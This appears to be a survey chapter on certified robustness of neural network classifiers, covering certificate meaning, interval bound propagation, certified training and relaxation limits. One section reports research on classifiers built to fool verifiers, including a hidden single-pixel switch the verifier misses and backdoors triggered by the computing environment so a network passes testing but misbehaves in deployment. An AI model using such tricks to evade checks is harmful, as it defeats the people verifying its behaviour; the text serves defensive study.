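Mangal and colleagues also give a sound way to combine networks by voting. The combined answer is certified only if the certified votes for the winning label outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes, since only networks without a certificate can change their vote within the ball. In a constructed example, three networks each certify 50 of 100 images, and with the right overlaps they together certify 75. Such gains were hard to achieve on real datasets, because the networks have to differ in which images they certify but still overlap enough to form a majority.

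## What a certificate guarantees and what it leaves open

A certificate covers one network, one input and one perturbation set. The cascades of Wong and colleagues failed because a certificate for one network doesn't apply to a classifier built from several. How someone can use a certificate depends on whether they know the correct class and whether they fix ε in advance.

### Certifying test images and flagging attacks

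The bounds J_j on the margins of the true class certify individual images in a labelled test set, and the certified error measures how many images they fail to certify.

Nobody knows the true label once the network is in use, so Wong and Kolter bound the margins of the predicted class instead. If all of these bounds are positive at an input x, every input within ε of x gets the same label as x. Such an x cannot be an adversarial example made by changing a correctly classified image x* by at most ε, because x* lies within ε of x and the network would have to misclassify it too. An operator who flags every input without a certificate therefore catches every attack of this kind.

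Flagging every image without a certificate causes false alarms on unaltered images. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has a clean error of 1.80% and a certified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1. The difference, 4.02% of the test images, is the share that is correctly classified but has no certificate, and all of these images would be flagged. The misclassified images may or may not be flagged, so the total is between 4.02% and 5.82%. The same calculation gives 12.8% to 34.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 20.3% to 40.7% on the house numbers of SVHN. With the ordinarily trained MNIST network, the operator would have to flag every correctly classified image.

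An operator needs a plan for flagged inputs, such as a human check. An attacker who can't cause an undetected error may still be able to trigger alarms. A change larger than ε can move an image far enough into another class's region that the bound certifies the wrong label.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Instead of fixing ε, one can look for the largest ε at which the certificate still holds. This radius is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Wong and Kolter's bound falls as ε grows, so the largest certified ε is where the smallest J_j reaches zero. They find it with Newton's method, which took five or six steps per MNIST image.

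In the network with two hidden units, both units are unstable once ε exceeds 0.375. From there on, the fixed-slope bound at the input (0.5, 0.25) works out as

J = 0.875 + 0.1406/ε − 2ε,

which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.56. The true distance to the boundary is 0.75, and the gradient bound of Raghunathan and colleagues gives 0.62.

On MNIST, Wong and Kolter found a certified radius of around 0.007 for correctly classified images after standard training. After training on the bound at radius ε = 0.1, the certified radius was about 0.1, as expected.

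The fourteenfold increase overstates the gain in robustness because the bound is much looser on the ordinary network. PGD at ε = 0.1 failed on about 18% of the test images for that network, and some of these may be more than 0.1 from the decision boundary. But part of the gain is real, because the same attack succeeded on most of the other images.

Misclassified images tended to lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. A small radius is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, though an image with a large radius can still be misclassified.

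### Stable answers can be wrong

A network that labels every image "3" is certifiably robust at every input and radius, but it is wrong on about 90% of MNIST. Wong and Kolter's network for smartphone sensor readings apparently came close to this at ε = 1, where its output seemed not to depend on the input. If so, a detector based on its certificates would never flag an input, even though more than 80% of the network's answers were wrong. For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, up to 1.80% of the test images could have a wrong label that is certified.

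The certified error of 5.82% also describes a particular test set of 10,000 MNIST images. For new digits from the same source, sampling error could move the rate up or down by about half a percentage point, and for digits from a different source the rate could be quite different. The average also doesn't show whether any given new image is safe, which requires computing the bound at that image.

A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. At ε = 0.6, the linear bound for the two-unit network is −0.09, so it gives no certificate, but the exact worst margin is 0.3, so no attack exists at this ε. The gradient bound is 0.05, which does certify the input. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger one.

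### A certificate fits the network trained for it

Two sound bounds can differ far more than this. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, each with a single hidden layer of 500 units. They had trained one with their semidefinite penalty. Wong and Kolter trained the other on the linear bound and supplied it for the comparison.

| Network | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear bound |
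|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

For the first network, the linear bound certifies only 1% of the images, although the semidefinite bound proves that at least 65% are safe. For the second, the semidefinite bound certifies 7%, although the linear bound proves that at least 74% are safe. Loose bounds therefore account for at least 64 of the 99 percentage points left uncertified for the first network and at least 67 of the 93 for the second.

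The formulas suggest why. The gradient bound allows any combination of hidden units to be on, so it is small only if the weights keep the gradient small for every combination. Training on the linear bound doesn't require this, because it can leave large weights on a unit that stays off throughout the ball. An example is m(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) + 1 at x = 0 with ε = 0.9. Both units are off across the whole range, so the linear bound gives the exact margin of 1. The gradient bound allows for both being on at once and gives 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8.

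The semidefinite penalty has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the weights, so it does not reward moving a unit's range to one side of zero. Many units can therefore stay unstable, and each unstable unit whose output reduces the margin lowers the linear bound.

A certified error depends on both the network and the verifier. Someone who checks a certifiably trained network with the wrong verifier may conclude that it has no robustness.

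Ranking networks by their own certificates can also mislead. By that measure, the linear-trained network has the lower certified error, at 26% against 35% for the semidefinite-trained network. But the tighter semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues developed later put the semidefinite-trained network's certified error at 20% on 1,000 test images, below the 22% error that PGD caused on the linear-trained network. The semidefinite-trained network was therefore probably more robust, although a two-point gap is small for a sample of that size.

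Raghunathan and colleagues compare this dependence on training with ordinary software. For most interesting properties of programs, no decision method works on every possible program, but programmers can write programs so that a proof is possible. Similarly, training can produce networks that suit a particular method of proof.

### Real-number proofs and rounded arithmetic

All the bounds so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits, so a single operation normally has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. These errors build up over the many operations in a network and depend on the order of the operations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even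 in the more precise 64-bit format, working from left to right, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can invalidate a certificate by making the certifier compute a bound that is slightly too high, or by making the network produce scores that differ from those in the proof.

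Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can produce false certificates for normally built networks. They trained small networks on PGD examples and checked them with the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which itself computes in floating point. They darkened certified test images until the verifier could only just prove them safe, so that the worst margin in the perturbation set was almost zero and rounding could change the predicted class. They tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five standard implementations of the network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input inside the supposedly safe set that the running network classified differently. One fast but less accurate convolution algorithm accounted for 32 of the 82.

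Looser bounds were less vulnerable to rounding error. CROWN, the linear bound with adaptive slopes, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, all of which the complete verifier had declared safe. A loose bound underestimates the worst-case margin, usually by much more than the rounding error, so it tends not to certify images whose margins are small enough for rounding to matter. Wong and Kolter's bound is closely related to CROWN and is presumably less vulnerable for the same reason.

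Murray examined how far such slack can be trusted, using a certifier that, like the spectral bound, bounds how fast each margin can change anywhere in the input space. The certifier used exact arithmetic and was formally proved correct, so the only remaining source of error was the network's own rounding. For three naturally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a PGD search found no counterexample with ordinary 8-bit pixel values to any test image's certificate. The search may have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor concern for an honestly trained network with a loose certificate.

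### Networks built to mislead a verifier

The risk is much greater when an attacker supplies the network. Zombori and colleagues started from an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method and added a hidden switch that makes the network output a different digit when one corner pixel exceeds a low brightness threshold. The switch relies on a small number that the network preserves when it runs, but that the verifier's solver loses when it adds and subtracts very large numbers.

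The complete verifier reported a worst-case error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because an attacker could activate the switch on any test image, whether or not it was near a decision boundary, by changing a single pixel by about 0.05.

Networks can also be designed to make incomplete verifiers issue false certificates. Jia and Rinard built a small network for which CROWN gave a false certificate. Murray added large biases to the three natural networks that nearly cancel in real arithmetic but greatly amplify the rounding errors. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search then refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for MNIST images at the usual radius, 2.5% of those for Fashion-MNIST and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10. Because the search is incomplete, more of the certificates may be false.

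Murray also describes backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of summation or the numerical precision, rather than by the input. A network with such a backdoor can behave well on the machine where someone tests it and badly on the one where it runs. Checking the weights alone can't rule this out, because the same weights produce both behaviours.

### What it costs to account for rounding

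The simplest response to rounding error is to add a safety margin. A verifier could check the network at ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only at 0.09999, or require each classification margin to exceed a small threshold. Few inputs would lose their certificate. Jia and Rinard object that a safety margin guarantees nothing unless someone has proved that the rounding error is smaller, and an attacker who designs the network can make that error as large as they like.

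Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. A relative change of at most one part in a billion left the original network's accuracy and verified error unchanged, but it disrupted the exact cancellation that the hidden switch depended on. About half the time, this disables the switch permanently. In one case where the switch still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They present the method only as a defence against their own attack, and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

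A real guarantee requires a proof that covers the rounding. One way is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and widens the limits enough to contain whatever the network's own arithmetic can produce. Murray instead computes the bound in the usual way and then subtracts a separate limit on the rounding error. If L_j is the fastest rate at which the margin over rival j can change and E_j is the most that rounding can distort that margin anywhere in the ball, the input gets a certificate when

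m_j(x) > L_j·ε + E_j for every rival j.

Murray compared this check with GPUPoly, a version of the DeepPoly verifier for graphics processors that also accounts for rounding. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks.

| Dataset | Murray's check, rounding ignored | Murray's check, rounding included | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
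| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

The two methods use different perturbation sets, and the networks were trained for Murray's type of bound, so the fair comparison is between the two columns for each method. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray's single term lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where using measurements from a 64-bit run raises it from 16.96% to 27.52%. The check rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted.

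Accounting for rounding at 64-bit precision did not reduce the number of inputs either method could certify, but the network must then also run at that precision. Neither method could certify any inputs at 16-bit precision.

Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's own rounding, but it is slow. For the CIFAR-10 network, computing the layers' stretch factors with exact fractions takes tens of hours, while Murray's method, which uses floating point and tracks the error, takes 19.5 seconds. An exact verifier's proof also does not cover a network that itself runs with rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Verification can then be sound and complete, but researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust.

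A proof that includes rounding holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Murray's proof covers standard rounding after each operation, but not the merged operations and special-purpose hardware that many deployed systems use. Running the network with reproducible software libraries would at least fix the calculation the proof has to cover, though *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural-network computations across different machines, notes that this considerably reduces performance and takes considerable engineering effort.

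## Interval bounds and why looser relaxations can train better networks

The naive layerwise bound that did so badly on Wong and Kolter's random network works well as a training objective. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on this bound and got lower certified errors than Wong and colleagues in most settings. The method is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

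### A centre and a radius for each unit

IBP encloses the values of each unit in an interval with centre μ and radius r. For the pixels, μ is the original image and every r equals ε. A linear layer Wz + b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. This is the dual-norm formula applied to each row, with a separate radius for each input. A ReLU acts on the two ends of the interval separately, so [μ − r, μ + r] becomes [ReLU(μ − r), ReLU(μ + r)], and the midpoint and half-width of the new interval go into the next layer.

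Each linear layer requires one matrix product for the centres and one for the radii, so the whole bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, however many pixels or unstable units there are.

In the network with two hidden units at ε = 0.5, the first layer's intervals are the exact pre-activation ranges, [−0.25, 1.75] and [−0.75, 1.25], and the ReLUs raise both lower ends to 0. The margin is the first ReLU output minus the second, plus 1, so IBP's lower bound on it is 0 − 1.25 + 1 = −0.25. IBP therefore gives no certificate at this radius, although the linear bound does.

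| ε | Exact worst margin | Linear bound, fixed slope | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.156 | −0.25 |

At ε = 0.125 every unit is stable and the linear bound is exact, but the interval bound is still 0.25 too low because IBP adds up the first pixel's effects through the two units, even though these effects cancel in the true margin. IBP can certify robustness only up to ε = 0.375, half the true distance to the decision boundary.

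### Training on the interval bound

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev had already trained networks this way in 2018 with a method called DiffAI. They adapted abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by running them on sets of values, so that its bounds could serve as a training loss. DiffAI also supported tighter sets such as zonotopes, which track how different units depend on the same inputs.

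Gowal and colleagues found that training directly on intervals was unstable, so, among other changes, they replaced DiffAI's loss with the cross-entropy at the worst-case margins and merged the last linear layer with the subtraction that gives the margin. Suppose the correct class scores 2h and the rival scores h, where the hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1. Separate intervals for the two scores allow a margin as low as 0 − 1 = −1, but the merged formula gives 2h − h = h, which is never negative.

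Their training loss also includes the clean image:

κ · loss(clean margins) + (1 − κ) · loss(interval lower bounds on the margins).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 during training, while ε rises from 0 to its final value. In their ablation, the gradual increase in ε proved necessary. The final training radius can exceed the test radius; their best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.1 was trained with a radius of 0.2.

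Gowal and colleagues timed training of a small MNIST network on one GPU. An epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with seven-step PGD and about two minutes with the random-projection method of Wong and colleagues. IBP's speed let Gowal and colleagues train networks with up to 230,000 hidden units on the usual small-image datasets and try many more settings.

Certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from a previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. A complete verifier with a time limit produced the new figures. The interval bound on its own comes surprisingly close to them:

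| Dataset and ε | Certified error, interval bound | Certified error, complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The bound is therefore nearly exact on networks trained with it, at least at the larger radii, even though it is useless on random networks. The gap is widest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the one setting where Gowal and colleagues did worse than Wong and colleagues.

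IBP also needed little enough compute to train on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 the certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a network that always predicts the same class. The clean error was 84.04%, too high for a usable classifier, so the result mainly shows that IBP can scale to this dataset.

### Keeping the first intervals narrow

The gradual increase in ε helps because intervals grow rapidly with depth in an untrained network. Suppose each unit has n inputs and random Gaussian weights with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A linear layer multiplies the interval radius by about nσ√(2/π), and the ReLU then halves it on average. The usual choice for ReLU networks, σ = √(2/n), keeps activations about the same size from layer to layer but multiplies the radius by about √(n/π) per layer, which is about 13 when n is 500.

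In 2021, Shi and colleagues proposed scaling the initial weights so that the radius stays constant from layer to layer, which gives σ = √(2π)/n in the calculation above. They also added regularisation terms early in training to discourage widening intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive units.

CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, instead tightens the last step. It computes the hidden units' bounds ℓ and u with intervals, then makes one backward pass with CROWN's linear bounds to get the margins. Full CROWN makes a backward pass for every layer, so its computation time grows with the square of the depth, while CROWN-IBP's grows linearly. In the two-unit example, the intervals for the hidden units are exact, so CROWN-IBP gives the same margin as CROWN, 0.125. In deeper networks, its bounds are usually tighter than IBP's and looser than CROWN's. The published training method combines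 this bound with plain IBP and shifts the weight towards IBP as training proceeds.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation that tighter bounds train better networks. They compared five relaxations on four datasets, using the same relaxation to train and certify each network. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it could certify against the radius for an ordinarily trained MNIST network, and computed the area under the curve.

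| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The results are for convolutional networks. IBP was best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

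The hBox relaxation handles linear layers exactly and uses a plain interval only for the output of an unstable ReLU. It is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. The best network for hBox must therefore reach at least the certified accuracy of the best network for IBP. Training with hBox still gave worse results, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights.

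### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the training loss. One is that, under some relaxations, the loss jumps when a weight changes slightly. This happens with CROWN because it switches the lower bounding line of an unstable ReLU between slope 0 and slope 1.

Their example has one weight, w, and computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. The pre-activation ranges from ℓ = w − 1 to u = w + 1. When w is between −1 and 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and gives a lower bound of 1, which is exact. Just above w = 0, it switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to w, almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop, so a gradient step can cross it and land in a much worse region. The hBox relaxation has similar jumps where an unstable unit becomes stable. IBP is always continuous, and so is Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which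 uses parallel lines. The slope of those lines, u/(u − ℓ), tends to 1 as ℓ approaches 0 and to 0 as u approaches 0, which matches the exact treatment of stable units.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ in a fixed direction and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ. The degree stays at 1 under IBP, so the bounds are piecewise linear. For CROWN and the parallel lines, the degree can be as high as 2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the width of each layer and B is the number of hidden ReLU layers after the first. For two hidden layers of 100 units, this limit is 60,000, compared with 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. Such high-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

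These limits are worst cases, and the two properties do not fully predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet it outperformed the parallel lines, which are only sensitive, in all six combinations.

A more direct test by Jovanović and colleagues adds jumps to IBP on purpose. Before every ReLU layer, one version widens each interval by a constant ω at both ends. Other versions widen it by an amount between 0 and ω that rises and drops like a sawtooth as the end of the interval moves. The sawtooth versions are all tighter than the constant one, and their number of teeth per unit of length controls how often the bound jumps. The certified accuracies on MNIST for ω = 2, averaged over four runs, were:

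| Version | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant widening | 73.4% |
| 1 tooth | 78.3% |
| 10 teeth | 75.6% |
| 100 teeth | 68.0% |
| 300 teeth | 24.9% |
| 1,000 teeth | 11.3% |

The tighter bound still trains the better network when there are only a few jumps. Training fails completely when there are many, since 11.3% is about the accuracy a network gets by giving every digit the same label. This is good evidence that discontinuity can matter more than tightness, although the artificial jumps may not resemble CROWN's.

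Removing the jumps from existing relaxations was difficult. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 stops the slope from switching but creates a new jump where a unit turns permanently off. Using the same line for those units makes the bound continuous but much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modifications Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed IBP.

Lee and colleagues also argued in 2021 that tighter relaxations create harder optimisation problems, and pointed to non-smooth losses, whose values vary a lot along the training path. Their theory assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its rate of change is bounded. Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP violate this assumption, so the theory can't explain why these methods perform poorly.

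### Propagation tightness

These findings explain why tight bounds are hard to train on, but not how training makes the interval bound so accurate. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this question by comparing IBP with the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs. For a network of linear layers W₁ to W_L without ReLUs, the two radii are

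- smallest box: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε
- IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε

with ε standing here for the vector of pixel radii. The smallest box multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first and adds everything up. The ratio of the smallest box's radius to IBP's is the propagation tightness, τ. It equals 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 when the interval is far too wide.

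For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute τ locally, keeping only the units that are on at the given input. This is exact when the ball is small enough that no unit switches. In the two-unit example, both units are on at the clean input and the margin's gradient is (0, 2), so its true radius is 2ε. The interval radius is 4ε, so τ is 0.5.

For two linear layers, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. The example fails this condition because the two paths from the first pixel have weights +1 and −1. The restriction is severe, since in a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² overall effects of inputs on outputs can have freely chosen signs, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

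Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with independent, zero-mean Gaussian weights and h units between them, τ, defined as the ratio of the expected radii, is about √(π/(2h)), or 0.056 for 500 units. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves it unchanged, so Shi and colleagues' initialisation makes the initial intervals narrower but no tighter relative to the true range.

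Training with interval bounds raises τ. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, assuming that τ is the same for every input-output pair, that the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that a weight change affects the interval radius proportionally more than the true radius. Under these conditions, a gradient step on the part of the loss caused by the perturbation does not reduce τ, to first order.

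Measurements on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network show the effect without these assumptions. COLT, a training method published in 2020, uses tighter relaxations and no interval bounds. Its accuracies below come from earlier literature.

| Training | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
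| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training makes interval analysis of the network almost exact, but clean accuracy drops as tightness increases. This tradeoff is not worthwhile at 2/255, where COLT certifies more images with hardly any propagation tightness, but IBP certifies more at 8/255. Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generally require such high tightness, which helps explain the success of losses that apply interval bounds to only part of the perturbation set.

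The theory also has consequences for network depth and width. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network, up to 16 times the standard width, kept raising certified training accuracy, with diminishing gains. They attribute the difference to tightness at initialisation, which falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. The gains from width were small on test images, where doubling it raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%.

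### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are what hold tight relaxations back, removing them from the loss should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + η)], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

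Balauca and colleagues prove that Gaussian averaging makes the loss continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that the original loss does not grow too fast for the average to exist. If the weights are bounded, the smoothed loss is also Lipschitz continuous. The effect of smoothing depends strongly on σ. On one small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

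Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One, called PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of weights θ + η and θ − η and moves towards the weights with the lower loss in each pair. It needs no gradients, but each step used 256 perturbed copies of the network. The table gives certified accuracies for a three-layer convolutional network, all checked with a complete verifier. They call CROWN's bound by its other name, DeepPoly.

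| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, the tighter bound does better in every row, as expected if the shape of the loss had been the obstacle. But ordinary IBP training still certifies the most images at the two larger radii, and at 8/255 smoothing slightly hurts CROWN. PGPE is a crude optimiser, as the drop in IBP's results under it shows, and Balauca and colleagues could only do short training runs. They also suggest that large radii need the strong regularisation that IBP provides.

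Their other estimate, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but where the loss jumps, it may not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss, even on average. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 45.36%, CROWN 53.16% and CROWN with RGS 54.91%.

In that comparison, CROWN beats IBP by almost eight points before smoothing. The linear bound also did better in Gowal and colleagues' results at the same radius. The paradox therefore seems to occur mainly at large radii. It also depends on the network, since IBP was slightly ahead of unsmoothed CROWN on the three-layer network.

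IBP needs little computation, which partly makes up for its looseness. A seven-layer network with 17.2 million parameters reached 55.99% with IBP, a little more than the smoothed five-layer network with 281,000. Balauca and colleagues reached 59.34% by widening the five-layer network to 1.25 million parameters, but training the seven-layer one on CROWN's bound required too much computation.

### The single-neuron barrier

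A relaxation limits what a verifier can prove, even with perfect optimisation. Wong and Kolter's triangles set a limit that Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each ReLU separately, as a function of its own pre-activation.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating one unit at a time. It relates each ReLU's output to all the inputs of its layer instead of to their weighted sum alone. In the two-unit example, the second unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and on the ball of radius 0.5 its output never exceeds

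x₁ − x₂/4 + 0.1875.

Checking the four corners of the ball is enough to confirm this, because a ReLU of a linear function is convex. Adding this one inequality to the linear program raises its bound from 0.219 to 0.5, the exact worst margin. At (0.25, −0.25), where the triangle had overstated the unit's output, the new inequality allows only the true value of 0.5.

### Which functions have exact bounds

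Many different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to analyse than others. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has a maximum of 1 on the interval from −1 to 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1, while IBP gives 2 because it allows both units to equal 1 at the same x.

According to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, earlier work had found convex piecewise linear functions of one variable that no ReLU network can compute while allowing an exact IBP analysis. They show that more advanced relaxations allow exact analysis for a larger class of one-variable functions, and that more precise relaxations can allow it for exponentially more networks computing the same function. With several variables, however, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds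 for all convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions, whichever network computes them.

For example, one network that computes max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper edge is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound on the network's output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1), where the true maximum is 1. The theorem of Baader and colleagues implies that rewriting the network can't remove this error completely.

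*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that every network that classifies just three points has some valid specification over those points that IBP cannot prove. The paper also proves a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points at distance 2 from one another, each with robust radius α, that no such network can classify with interval certificates for all of them. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α.

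These results seem to contradict *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), which proves that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, with interval bounds arbitrarily close to the function's true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this to more activation functions and studies how hard it is to construct such networks.

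The theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. The approximation theorems start with a function and a positive error tolerance, then choose a network, which may be very large. The three-point theorem starts with a fixed network and gives a specification that IBP can't prove for it, while the expressivity theorems allow no error. The stronger result for one hidden layer lets the network vary, but only within that depth.

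Certification requires only positive lower bounds on a classifier's margins, not exact bounds, so the impossibility of exact bounds does not by itself explain low certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues point out that interval-trained networks fall far short of what the approximation theorem allows. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find a network that good, or that the network would be small enough to use.

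### Relaxing several units together

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the joint outputs of several ReLUs in one convex set, which rules out combinations that separate triangles allow. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this does not remove the barrier. They consider the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the smallest convex set containing all of that layer's possible input-output pairs. For any convex polytope of inputs, such as an ℓ∞ ball, and any number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum output at least T above the relaxation's lower bound.

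Their example starts from a square of inputs, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. A linear layer followed by ReLUs maps two of its corners to (2, 0) and (0, 2), but no input reaches the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains both points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances to the midpoint. Its true minimum over the reachable points is 1, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

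Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't help in general, even if the number relaxed together grows in proportion to the network's depth. For any fixed proportion below 100%, inserting enough layers that copy their inputs keeps the two halves of the example apart. The failure disappears only when a single relaxation covers the entire network, which amounts to solving the original problem.

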